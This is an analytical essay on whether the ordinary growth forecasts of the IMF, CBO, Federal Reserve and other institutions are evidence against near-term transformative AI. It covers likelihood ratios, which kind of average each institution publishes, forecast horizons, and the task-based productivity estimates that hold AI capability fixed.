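# Whether conservative institutional AI forecasts are evidence against near-term transformative AI

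## The forecasts and the two ways to read them

Central banks, budget offices, commercial banks and international bodies publish forecasts of economic growth, which governments use to write budgets and investors use to price bonds. Nearly all of these forecasts have growth continuing at roughly its recent pace, or a little below it, for as far ahead as they run. Over the same years, a number of AI researchers, company heads and forecasters expect AI to change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, some of them by the early 2030s. The absence of such a change from the institutions' forecasts might mean that well-informed economists have considered it and think it unlikely. It might also mean very little, if the institutions use methods that would produce ordinary growth numbers whatever AI was about to do.

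### The numbers on each side

The best-known forecasts are in the *World Economic Outlook* (2026), which staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), an international lender to governments, write twice a year. In October 2026 they forecast world growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, and US growth of 2.3 percent in both years, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). Both world figures are below the 3.5 percent growth of 2025. Growth here means the inflation-adjusted increase in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year.

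Other institutions agree closely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares nine forecasts of US growth for 2025–2029. Eight are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent a year: those of the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the IMF, the OECD (a body of mostly rich countries), Goldman Sachs, Deloitte, the Conference Board and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The ninth, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, is 2.8 percent. The paper includes only two forecasts for the late 2040s, 1.3 and 1.6 percent, both slower than today's growth. The figures are not perfectly comparable, since some are for actual GDP and others for potential GDP, the output an economy can sustain without overheating. That might matter in a dispute over tenths of a percent, but the dispute over transformative AI is about much larger differences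 in growth.

People close to AI development give much higher figures. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites both, as well as Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop interprets this as growth of 100 percent a year, but two doublings in a decade require only about 15 percent a year, so Douglas may have meant growth no faster than Amodei's estimate.

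On 24 December 2025, Elon Musk posted that double-digit US growth was 12 to 18 months away and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Double-digit growth would then arrive between late December 2026 and June 2027, within the period for which the IMF expects 2.3 percent growth, so the two forecasts can hardly both come true.

Compounding makes these gaps larger than they look:

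| Annual growth | Who gives a figure near this | Time for the economy to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | Eight of the nine US forecasts | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 2.8 percent | White House budget office | 25 years | 1.3 |
| 10 percent | Low end of Amodei's range | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 15 percent | High end of Amodei's range | 5 years | 4.0 |
| 30 percent | Aschenbrenner | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
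| 100 percent | Musk's "triple-digit" | 1 year | 1,024 |

The insiders' figures are mostly remarks in essays, interviews and posts. Researchers who have built models that reach such rates tend to be more guarded about them. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. The highest, 30 percent, comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, said the figure was not a personal prediction for the US over the next ten years, because Erdil expects growth of that kind to take longer. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes an "extreme" path on which US growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, but attaches no probability to it.

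### Units and definitions

Estimates of AI's effect on growth are usually given in percentage points a year, so a rise in annual growth from 2 to 3.5 percent is 1.5 points. These annual figures are easy to confuse with totals over several years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.71 percent with Anton Korinek's 18 percent and calls the difference 25-fold. But Acemoglu's figure is the total gain over ten years, while Korinek's is growth per year. Acemoglu's estimate works out to about 0.07 percentage points a year, which makes the gap closer to 250-fold.

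Acemoglu's number is also narrower than a GDP forecast because it covers only total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists use TFP growth as their standard measure of technological progress, whereas GDP can also grow because an economy has more workers or machines. This distinction helps explain the slowdown in the long-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues report that the CBO forecasts TFP growth of 0.82 percent a year in 2025–2029 and 1.1 percent in the late 2040s. So the CBO expects technology to improve slightly faster even as the economy grows more slowly, and the slowdown must come from labour and capital.

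The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that forecasters often quantify this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A "short-timeline forecaster" is someone who thinks transformative AI is likely by the early 2030s.

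"Explosive growth" is a related term. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product (the GDP of all countries combined), about ten times the recent rate. For the US alone, ten times the recent rate would be nearer 20 or 25 percent. Double-digit growth is a much lower bar, and Tamay Besiroglu points out in Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?* that countries catching up with richer ones have reached it many times. In the richest economies, however, Davidson describes growth per person as constant for 150 years. Amodei's 10–15 percent a year, if it lasted, would break sharply with that trend but still fall short of explosive growth.

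### Disbelief or convention

On the informed-disbelief reading, the forecasts are conservative because experts considered transformative AI and judged its effects on growth unlikely. The best case for this reading starts with economists who accept almost all the strong claims about the technology itself. Charles Jones, a leading growth theorist, opens a 2026 journal article by saying that AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era." He expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly, but only a modest addition to total growth in the medium term. Jones also co-wrote the paper with the 15 percent scenario, so his forecast can't be put down to ignorance of the alternative. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post on the article, finds his reasons strong. The opinion piece that OODA Loop summarises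 goes further and calls double-digit growth in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years.

The institutions are also paying attention to AI. In October 2026, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, described its effect on employment as "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless" and said it will touch around 40 percent of jobs worldwide. Karger and colleagues thank seminar attendees at the CBO for comments on their study, so at least some people there have heard a presentation on rapid AI progress and growth. If people at these institutions still forecast 2 percent growth, the natural inference is that they have heard the argument and don't find it convincing.

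The convention reading attributes the same numbers to methods, habits and publishing rules that would keep them low even if transformative AI were near. The best evidence for it is the IMF's own page of assumptions. The IMF publishes a baseline forecast, a single central path for the economy that is conditional on stated assumptions. In the October outlook, these include exchange rates that stay at their average level of August 2026 (after adjustment for inflation), governments that keep to established policies, and oil at an average of $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027. The staff presumably don't believe that exchange rates will stand still. They hold them fixed because a forecast has to start somewhere, and it would be a mistake to read the assumption as a belief. The worry is that the forecast also assumes no economic transformation, but without stating it.

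The IMF's forecasts do make one assumption about AI, which according to Fortune is that the boom in AI demand will moderate. It is unclear whether the staff studied the boom and concluded that it will cool, or assumed it would because forecasters generally let booms fade. In either case, demand for chips and data centres is different from AI's effect on productivity, so the assumption is little evidence for or against transformative AI.

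*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) traces the divergence largely to the economists' view that "weak links", or production bottlenecks, seriously constrain growth. Coey's example is a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in whose model output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Someone who doubts that bottlenecks will constrain growth in the way the model assumes will learn little from its small numbers. On the informed-disbelief reading, however, a considered view about bottlenecks counts as expertise.

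The close agreement among the eight institutions' forecasts could reflect either convention or informed scepticism. AI Frontiers puts the range of published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth at 0.1 to 30 percent. With a range that wide, eight independent forecasts might be expected to differ by more than 0.2 points, which suggests convention. But eight informed sceptics would also make similar forecasts, particularly for a period that ends in 2029.

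Jones and Coey write about what academic economists think and how they model, so both readings need a further step before they apply to the people who produce the IMF's or the CBO's numbers. The two readings can also both be true. A forecaster may sincerely doubt that AI will transform the economy and also work under rules that would have produced the same 2 percent had the forecaster believed it. In that case, the published number is poor evidence of the forecaster's doubt, and the forecaster's reasons are the thing to examine.

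The answer may also differ between institutions. In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI could raise US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade once businesses had widely adopted it. They also noted that earlier productivity booms began some 20 years after the breakthrough behind them. The bank's forecast of about 2 percent for 2025–2029 fits that view, and informed disbelief, or at least an informed expectation of delay, describes it fairly well. When an institution has published no such analysis, there is much less reason to assume that its forecast reflects a judgement about AI.

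### Three claims that the debate runs together

The claim that AI will transform the economy soon combines three claims: that very capable AI will arrive soon, that people and firms will use it widely soon after, and that measured growth will then jump. Part of the confusion comes from treating these as one. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, distinguish capability, deployment and societal transformation in nearly the same way. They observe that AI researchers typically forecast capability while economists forecast economic transformation, so a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

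The claims form a chain, and doubts multiply along it. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance to the arrival of very capable AI by the early 2030s, a 50 percent chance to wide use soon after if it does arrive, and a 40 percent chance to a jump in growth if both happen. The product is 16 percent. This person is a firm believer in rapid AI progress and would still, if asked for a single most likely path, write down ordinary growth. (The percentages are only for illustration.)

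Each link is open to dispute. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that gap comes from the wording of the questions, but the respondents evidently expected a delay between machines being able to do the work and actually doing it. On the speed of adoption, US factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself, which no earlier technology could do.

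The step from wide use to growth is no more certain. In the model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Jones expects far less growth from very capable systems. Measured growth could also miss some of AI's effects, because GDP largely leaves out what people do for themselves at home, including what they do with AI. Early data don't settle the question. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, which they say is consistent with both a future of small effects and the very beginning of an extreme one.

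Institutional growth forecasts bear directly only on the claim about measured growth. A forecaster could predict 2 percent growth for 2029 because they think very capable AI is decades away, because they expect it next year but think hospitals and courts will take 20 years to adopt it, or because they expect quick adoption but small gains. A short-timeline AI forecast conflicts with the IMF's growth forecast only if it predicts the economic change as well as the capabilities, as forecasts using the tenfold-growth definition of transformative AI do.

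According to Karger and colleagues, Cunningham thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will progress, but their own survey found more disagreement over how very capable AI would affect the economy. If the survey is right, a low growth forecast is weaker evidence about when such AI will arrive than about what economic effects the forecaster expects from it.

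## What a published growth forecast can rule out

A growth forecast is evidence about near-term transformative AI only to the extent that the institution would have published a different forecast if transformative AI were coming soon. The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that institutions would forecast ordinary growth if transformative AI were near, divided by the probability that they would if it were not. A ratio of 1 means the forecasts are not evidence either way, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more they count against near-term transformative AI.

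Suppose someone puts the probability of near-term transformative AI at 40 percent, which is odds of 2 to 3, or 0.67. (All the probabilities in this example are illustrative.) If institutions would publish forecasts of ordinary growth with probability 0.95 when transformative AI is coming soon and 0.99 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 0.96. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.64, or a probability of 39 percent, so the forecasts barely change the person's belief. If the two probabilities are instead 0.5 and 0.95, the ratio is 0.53 and the person's belief falls to 26 percent.

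The dispute is over which pair is more accurate, and mostly over the first number in each, which is how often institutions would forecast ordinary growth if a transformation were coming. Nearly everyone agrees that they would forecast ordinary growth if ordinary growth were coming. To lower the same person's probability of a transformation to 10 percent, the ratio would have to be one sixth, which means that institutions would forecast ordinary growth only about 16 percent of the time when a transformation was on the way.

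An institution publishes an unusual forecast only if its forecasters come to expect the transformation and the published number reflects that expectation. If each step would happen 70 percent of the time, the chance of an unusual forecast is about half, as in the second pair. If forecasters would see the transformation coming 25 percent of the time, and the published number would reflect it in 20 percent of those cases, the chance is 5 percent, as in the first pair.

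The convention reading is mostly a claim about how expectations become published forecasts. The informed-disbelief reading requires more than sincere disbelief, because if economists would doubt transformative AI whether or not it was coming, their doubt would give an outsider no evidence either way.

Forecasters' record on recessions gives some reason to think that both steps often fail. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reported in *IMF Forecasts Evaluation 2014* (2014) that neither the IMF nor private forecasters had predicted the onset of recessions very well, and that IMF economists could minimise scrutiny of their numbers by staying close to the consensus. If forecasters elsewhere do the same, eight similar forecasts are much weaker evidence than eight independent ones. Transformative AI may be even harder to predict, because it lacks the many precedents that recessions have.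 But the office thought that staff might see wrongly predicting a recession as worse than wrongly predicting a boom, so the pressure against forecasting fast growth may be weaker.

### Mean, median and most likely value

A forecaster who takes transformative AI seriously may still publish an ordinary growth forecast, depending on whether the institution reports the mean, the median or the mode. The mean is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The median is the value that growth is equally likely to land above or below. The mode is the most likely outcome.

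A forecaster might see a 14 percent chance of 15 percent growth and an 86 percent chance of 2.3 percent growth. The mean is then about 4.1 percent (0.14 × 15 + 0.86 × 2.3), but the median and the most likely value are both 2.3 percent, the same as if the forecaster had not considered AI.

The example is slightly too simple, because ordinary growth also varies. The CBO (2026) estimates a two-thirds chance that US growth in 2026 will be between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. The table below repeats the calculation with ordinary outcomes following a bell curve of about that width, centred on 2.3 percent, and transformative outcomes spread evenly between 10 and 20 percent.

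| Forecaster's chance of transformation | Mean | Median | Most likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 14 percent | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 40 percent | 7.4 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 60 percent | 9.9 | 11.7 | 2.3 |

A forecast of the most likely growth rate rules out very little. That rate stays at about 2.3 percent even when the forecaster thinks a transformation is more likely than not, because the transformative outcomes cover such a wide range that none of them is as probable on its own.

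The median is more revealing. If an institution publishes a true median of about 2 percent, its forecasters probably don't give transformation a 40 percent chance within the period, because their median would then be 4 percent. They could easily give it 14 percent, which raises the median by only 0.4 points. (Growth averaged over several years varies less than growth in one year, so a median forecast of the average would move less than the table shows.)

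A mean would be the most informative figure. If ordinary growth is 2.0 percent and a forecaster publishes a mean of 2.3 percent, the forecaster can be assigning at most about a 2 percent chance to 15 percent growth.

### What the institutions say they publish

For the *Summary of Economic Projections* (Federal Reserve, 2025), participants in the US central bank's June 2025 policy meeting each submitted "projections of the most likely outcomes" for growth, unemployment and inflation, based on their own view of appropriate monetary policy. The headline figure is the median across participants, as in the Federal Reserve's (2024) chart of growth projections. It is therefore a median of most likely values, which is different from a median outcome. A participant who gave transformative AI a 40 percent chance could correctly project 2 percent growth. If just under half of the participants thought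 15 percent growth the most likely outcome, the headline figure would still show ordinary growth.

The UK's independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the government's budgets, describes a median forecast. In *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts*, the OBR says that, all else equal, growth has a 50 percent chance of coming in above its forecast and a 50 percent chance of coming in below it. This is the most precise of the four institutions' descriptions, and according to the table above, it makes the OBR's number the most informative about what its forecasters believe.

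The CBO (2026) aims for "the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law." This sounds like a median, but the word "likely" leaves some doubt. If the staff first set aside outcomes they consider unlikely and then take the middle of the rest, a 14 percent chance of explosive growth would have no effect on the number. The forecast is also conditional on tax and spending laws generally staying as they are, which might not hold for long in an economy growing at 15 percent a year.

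It is harder to tell which kind of average the IMF publishes. It called its central path a "reference forecast" in April 2026 and a "baseline" in October, and neither term specifies one. The best clue is *Predictive Density Aggregation* (Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues, 2020), a staff working paper on how to estimate the full range of possible outcomes for world growth. At the time, the IMF drew the range around its forecast as a bell curve whose two sides could have different widths. The paper proposes a replacement for that curve and a way to re-centre the new curve's mode, or most likely value, on a given forecast. This suggests that some IMF economists thought of the published figure as a most likely value, although the paper gives its authors' views and not IMF policy.

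The IMF's figure is also unlikely to be a mean, because it rests on conditions. The October forecasts assume that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). A mean would have given some weight to the possibility that they won't.

All four institutions also publish some account of uncertainty, but the bands around their central forecasts are mostly based on history, so they may not reflect the chance of a boom. The OBR bases its bands on the size and distribution of past official forecast errors, and the Federal Reserve also uses historical errors. *Global Prospects and Policies* (2026), a chapter of the IMF's April outlook, bases its range on past economic shocks, deliberately oversampling years with negative shocks to growth and giving prominence to the oil crises of the 1970s. The vertical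 axis of its chart for US growth through 2031 stops at 6 percent.

Past errors and shocks include no AI-driven transformation, so forecast bands based on them can't include one either. The top of such a band is therefore not a judgement that faster growth is nearly impossible. Even taken at face value, the CBO's band for 2026 rules out little. If the remaining third of the probability splits evenly, there is a one in six chance of growth above 3.9 percent, and the CBO gives no limit on how far above. The OBR regards future shocks as impossible to predict, and considers its analysis of risks at least as important to policymakers as its central forecast.

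### The horizon problem

A forecast can also look ordinary because it ends too early to show much of AI's effect on growth. If very capable AI arrives in year four of a five-year forecast and takes two years to come into wide use (the diffusion lag), growth changes in year six. The forecast could be correct for every year it covers and still not show that change. Even if growth rose to 4 percent in year five, the five-year average would rise only from 2.3 to 2.6 percent.

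Most of the prominent forecasts cover only a few years, so they can't rule out a later takeoff in growth. According to the Federal Reserve's *What is the Summary of Economic Projections?*, participants give figures for the current year, the following two years and the "longer run". The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* of autumn 2026 covers the five years to 2031–32. The eight US forecasts that cluster around 2 percent end in 2029. Someone who expects the economy to take off in 2032 should still expect those eight forecasts to look as they do, so for that person the likelihood ratio is close to 1, whatever the forecasters privately believe.

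Longer forecasts are harder to reconcile with near-term transformative AI. The CBO projects that US growth will average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. If growth instead jumped to 15 percent in 2032 and stayed there, the average for the decade would be about 8 percent. So the CBO's central projection conflicts with a transformation in the early 2030s, unless the growth effects take several more years to appear.

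Official projections also show ordinary growth in the 2040s and 2050s. Timing alone is a poor explanation for the two US forecasts of 1.3 and 1.6 percent growth in the late 2040s. If forecasters accepted the surveyed AI researchers' median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and expected such machines to cause explosive growth fairly quickly, they would give such growth a substantial chance by the end of the 2040s, and their median forecast ought to start rising. A forecast that stays at 1.3 percent must have another explanation. The forecasters may doubt that AI will arrive even by then, doubt that it will do much for growth, or routinely extend present trends.

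The long projections are better evidence than the short ones because they cover the years in dispute, but they may also be worse evidence, since fewer institutions make them and nobody can have much direct evidence about growth in 2048. If the institutions rely on historical averages for lack of anything better, the convention reading applies more strongly to the long projections than to the short ones.

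### When silence is informative

If an official forecast of 15 percent growth would raise someone's belief in transformative AI, the lack of one has to lower that belief at least slightly. Otherwise, checking official forecasts could only make the person more confident. Short-timeline forecasters therefore can't ignore conservative forecasts by saying that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," which is wrong as a general rule.

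But an unusual forecast can raise belief much more than its absence lowers it. In the first pair of probabilities above, institutions have a 5 percent chance of publishing an unusual forecast if transformative AI is near and a 1 percent chance if it isn't. Such a forecast would have a likelihood ratio of 5 and raise belief from 40 to 77 percent. Its absence lowers belief only to 39 percent, because the forecast was improbable either way. With the second pair, an unusual forecast would raise belief to 87 percent, and its absence lowers it to 26 percent.

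In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, the philosopher Brewer criticises a related position, the "Probabilistic View", on which absence of evidence counts as evidence of absence when finding evidence is highly expected. Brewer objects that scientists who study the distant past regularly argue from missing evidence, even though they typically had no high expectation of finding any. Brewer thinks they are justified because the absence gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. Similarly, the lack of explosive growth in the forecasts is a good reason to find out how institutions make them. But changing one's probability still requires the likelihood ratio, which can be applied even when the evidence wasn't highly expected. If a forecast was only slightly more probable under one hypothesis, its absence is still weak evidence against that hypothesis.

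A forecast of ordinary growth is most informative about transformative AI when the forecasters considered AI explicitly, the forecast covers the years in dispute, and a modest probability of transformation would have changed the published number. A ten-year mean forecast from a team that had modelled rapid AI progress would meet these conditions, and if it showed ordinary growth, it would be strong evidence against short timelines. The Federal Reserve's most likely values for the next two years are close to the opposite case, because they cover a short period and a modest probability of transformation would not change them.

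In a passage on productivity in the IMF's April chapter, the staff write that AI "is not part of the reference forecast" but may become a major force as more sectors adopt it. Because the forecast leaves out AI's productivity gains, it can hardly be a judgment on them. Elsewhere in the chapter, IMF staff estimate that US GDP would be 0.5 percent higher in 2027 if US firms adopted AI more deeply and gained more productivity from it than expected. This estimate is better evidence of their views on AI than the reference forecast because it addresses what AI might add to growth. But they chose to model a moderate surprise, so the estimate doesn't show what they think about transformative AI.

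## What the institutions' forecasts and scenario papers assume

The institutions' economists have mostly published their views on AI outside the main forecasts, in studies that estimate how much AI will add to growth and in scenario papers about what would happen if AI became far more capable. Many of the studies use the same short calculation, which is based on roughly what AI could do at the time.

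### The task-based calculation

The calculation comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), the source of the estimate of 0.71 percent over ten years. The paper treats the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which AI can make cheaper. If that is all AI does, then by Hulten's theorem, making a small part of the economy cheaper to run raises total productivity by about that part's share of GDP multiplied by the cost saving. For example, if haircuts make up 1 percent of GDP and hairdressers cut the cost of providing them by 20 percent, total productivity rises by about 0.2 percent.

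Cunningham lists the numbers that Acemoglu uses for AI, and the sum goes as follows.

1. AI could help with or take over about 20 percent of the tasks in the US economy. Economists call these tasks "exposed" to AI.
2. Firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks within ten years, which makes 4.6 percent of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23).
3. On each of those tasks, AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost.
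4. Labour is only part of what a task costs. Acemoglu's total implies a labour share of about 57 percent, so the saving on the full cost is about 15.4 percent (0.27 × 0.57).

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15.4 percent gives 0.71 percent. Acemoglu presents this as an upper limit and thinks the true figure is probably below 0.53 percent, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends more on context.

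The first three inputs describe early systems, so they would stay the same even if AI in 2030 could do three times as many tasks. The 20 percent comes from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated which tasks language models and software built on them could speed up. The 23 percent comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and Acemoglu applies the figure to AI in general. The 27 percent comes from experiments in which workers used early AI assistants.

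The price of using certain frontier models has also dropped by over 99 percent, according to *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a note by IMF staff (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026). That should raise the share of tasks that firms find profitable to automate, even if the models had not improved.

The table below varies the inputs but holds the formula and the labour share fixed. The first row is Acemoglu's, and the others are illustrations.

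| Tasks exposed | Share of those profitable to automate | Labour cost saved | Added productivity over ten years | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 23 percent | 27 percent | 0.71 percent | 0.07 points |
| 20 percent | 100 percent | 27 percent | 3.1 percent | 0.3 points |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 7.1 percent | 0.7 points |
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 27 percent | 15.4 percent | 1.4 points |

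The result is very sensitive to the inputs. In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure.

The last row assumes that AI can help with every task in the economy and that every firm finds it profitable. Even then, a 27 percent saving on labour would add only about 1.4 points a year to growth. This figure is rough because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. With a 27 percent saving, the calculation can't produce explosive growth at any level of adoption. Growth also returns to its old rate once firms have automated all the profitable tasks, unless AI keeps improving or speeds up innovation, and the calculation includes neither.

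*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but sets aside the most important ones in a single sentence. This is a fair criticism of how people use his 0.71 percent estimate, but less so of the mathematics, because Acemoglu states the condition that AI's effects must come from making tasks cheaper. Given that condition and his inputs, the estimate is about right. But people who quote it against short timelines usually leave out the condition, which short-timeline forecasters mostly expect not to hold.

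### What the other studies hold fixed

Ten of the fourteen estimates in Cunningham's November 2025 compendium fall between roughly 0.1 and 1.5 points a year. Cunningham finds that many economists' estimates assume no further progress in AI and leave out its effect on innovation. The compendium's notes on individual papers help check whether this is true of the institutions' estimates. The notes cover work from the OECD, the IMF, the European Central Bank (ECB), Goldman Sachs and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. They also cover the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that analyses US government policy.

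| Study | Added growth, points a year | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2024 (US) | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) | AI cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent |
| ECB, 2025 (euro area) | 0.3 (TFP) | Acemoglu's method, with new ratings of 16,937 tasks |
| IMF, 2025 (Europe) | 0.2 (productivity) | Acemoglu's method, over five years only |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 (US) | 0.15 (productivity) | Acemoglu's method, but labour savings grow from 25 to 40 percent over several decades |
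| Goldman Sachs, 2023 (US) | 1.5 (labour productivity) | AI can do tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty |
| BIS, 2024 | 1.5 (productivity) | The 1.5 points are themselves an assumption, based on earlier studies |

The table mostly supports Cunningham. The notes on the OECD, ECB and IMF papers list no assumption that AI will become more capable over the forecast period. Goldman Sachs stated the most explicit limit on what AI can do. It also excluded outdoor and physical work, so its estimate doesn't account for robots.

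Three of the six studies use Acemoglu's method, and the BIS economists took their 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and from a paper by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, so there are fewer independent estimates than institutions. The compendium lists the BIS paper as one of the four high estimates, at 2.5 points a year, because the BIS economists also modeled how higher productivity would spread through investment and between industries. They found that GDP would be almost 30 percent higher after ten years. This result assumes an AI boom of a given size, so it is not evidence of how large the boom will be.

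Misch and colleagues, in their IMF paper, are the most candid about the method's limits. They look only five years ahead, where Acemoglu looks ten, because they think the framework doesn't capture AI's long-term transformational effects. Anyone who cites their estimate of 1 percent over five years as evidence against a transformation in 2032 is applying it to effects they meant to exclude.

The main exception on AI progress is Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), in which both the reach of AI and the savings from it grow. The paper counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. According to Cunningham's summary, 42 percent of jobs meet that test, and AI will probably affect about 10 percent of current GDP, rising to perhaps 15 percent within two decades. Even so, AI's projected contribution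 to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, about when short-timeline forecasters expect growth to accelerate sharply.

After that peak, the projected contribution to growth fades. GDP is 1.5 percent higher than it would otherwise be by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075, so AI adds only about 0.04 percentage points a year to growth between 2055 and 2075. In this projection AI matures much as earlier technologies did. The group largely assumes this pattern rather than deriving it, because it bases adoption on historical experience and assumes that only 23 percent of exposed tasks ever become profitable to automate. The projection also excludes better or new products and new kinds of task, and its author asks readers to treat it with considerable caution.

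The clearest exception on innovation is a 2023 paper by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who were not writing for a forecasting institution. They suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive. Cognitive work is about 60 percent of the economy, so output rises by 18 percent, which they spread over ten years. They then add one percentage point to annual growth because more productive researchers and managers should also innovate faster. Output nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a rise of about a third under the CBO's productivity projection at the time. This helps sceptics by showing that including innovation doesn't by itself produce explosive growth. But the one point is again an assumption, and it could be too low if AI did research on its own.

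Growth becomes much faster in models where the share of tasks that AI can do keeps rising. In a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, tasks differ in complexity, and AI can do every task below a threshold that grows exponentially. If the threshold passes the most complex human task within 20 years, growth rises to about 18 percent a year. In Epoch AI's model, growth exceeds 30 percent only if AI automates about 50 to 70 percent of tasks, and how soon that leads to a takeoff depends on how much the remaining tasks slow down the rest. These models are no more neutral than Acemoglu's, since they assume the continued progress that the other studies leave out. Korinek and Suh also include a "business as usual" case, in which the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit.

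So the low and high estimates are mostly answers to different questions. An economist who holds AI fixed at its 2023 or 2024 level will get the same small number whether or not much better AI is about to arrive. The likelihood ratio for that number is therefore close to 1, so the number can't count as evidence against better AI. Likewise, a 1995 estimate of what dial-up modems would add to the economy would not have been evidence about whether broadband was coming.

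An economist could reasonably defend holding AI fixed in two ways. The first is that adoption is slow, so much of the economy may still be using something like today's AI in ten years. This has some force over five years, but it is a claim about how long adoption takes, and it needs separate evidence. The second is that the economist expects AI progress to stall. In that case the low productivity forecast does reflect disbelief in further AI progress, but the calculation adds nothing to the economist's reasons for that disbelief.

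### Papers that do consider transformative AI

Institutions have also published work on much more capable AI. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a June 2025 article by Wynne and Derr for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charts US GDP per person since 1870 and extends it to 2050 along several paths. Two paths depict a "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the economy rapidly and unpredictably. In one, machines become able to produce everything and scarcity ends, while in the other they turn malevolent and humanity goes extinct.

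Wynne and Derr say there is "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either path. They think a more reasonable scenario might be that AI adds 0.3 points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which would make GDP per person a few thousand dollars higher in 2050. Of these documents, theirs comes closest to informed disbelief, because two people at a central bank considered explosive growth, drew it on a chart, and gave a reason for discounting it.

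The reason is fairly weak, though. Growth data would not show a transformation before it began, so their absence in 2025 was to be expected on either view. Evidence about AI's abilities would be more relevant, and the examples they cite, such as AI that predicts the structure of proteins, are ones they regard as hints that AI could speed up discovery. Their choice of 0.3 points is also hard to explain by a lack of evidence. It is the bottom of a range from Goldman Sachs that runs to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.5, and they give no reason for preferring the bottom to the middle. (The article carries the usual notice that the views are the authors' and not the bank's.)

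Their chart also includes a path on which AI doesn't raise growth above its historical trend. US GDP per person has grown by about 1.9 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine and computers, and on this path AI is the latest technology to sustain that growth. A baseline forecast therefore doesn't necessarily leave out AI. A forecaster who extends the historical trend implicitly assumes that some new technology will sustain it, and may have AI in mind. But the forecast does leave out the possibility that AI will do more for growth than earlier technologies did.

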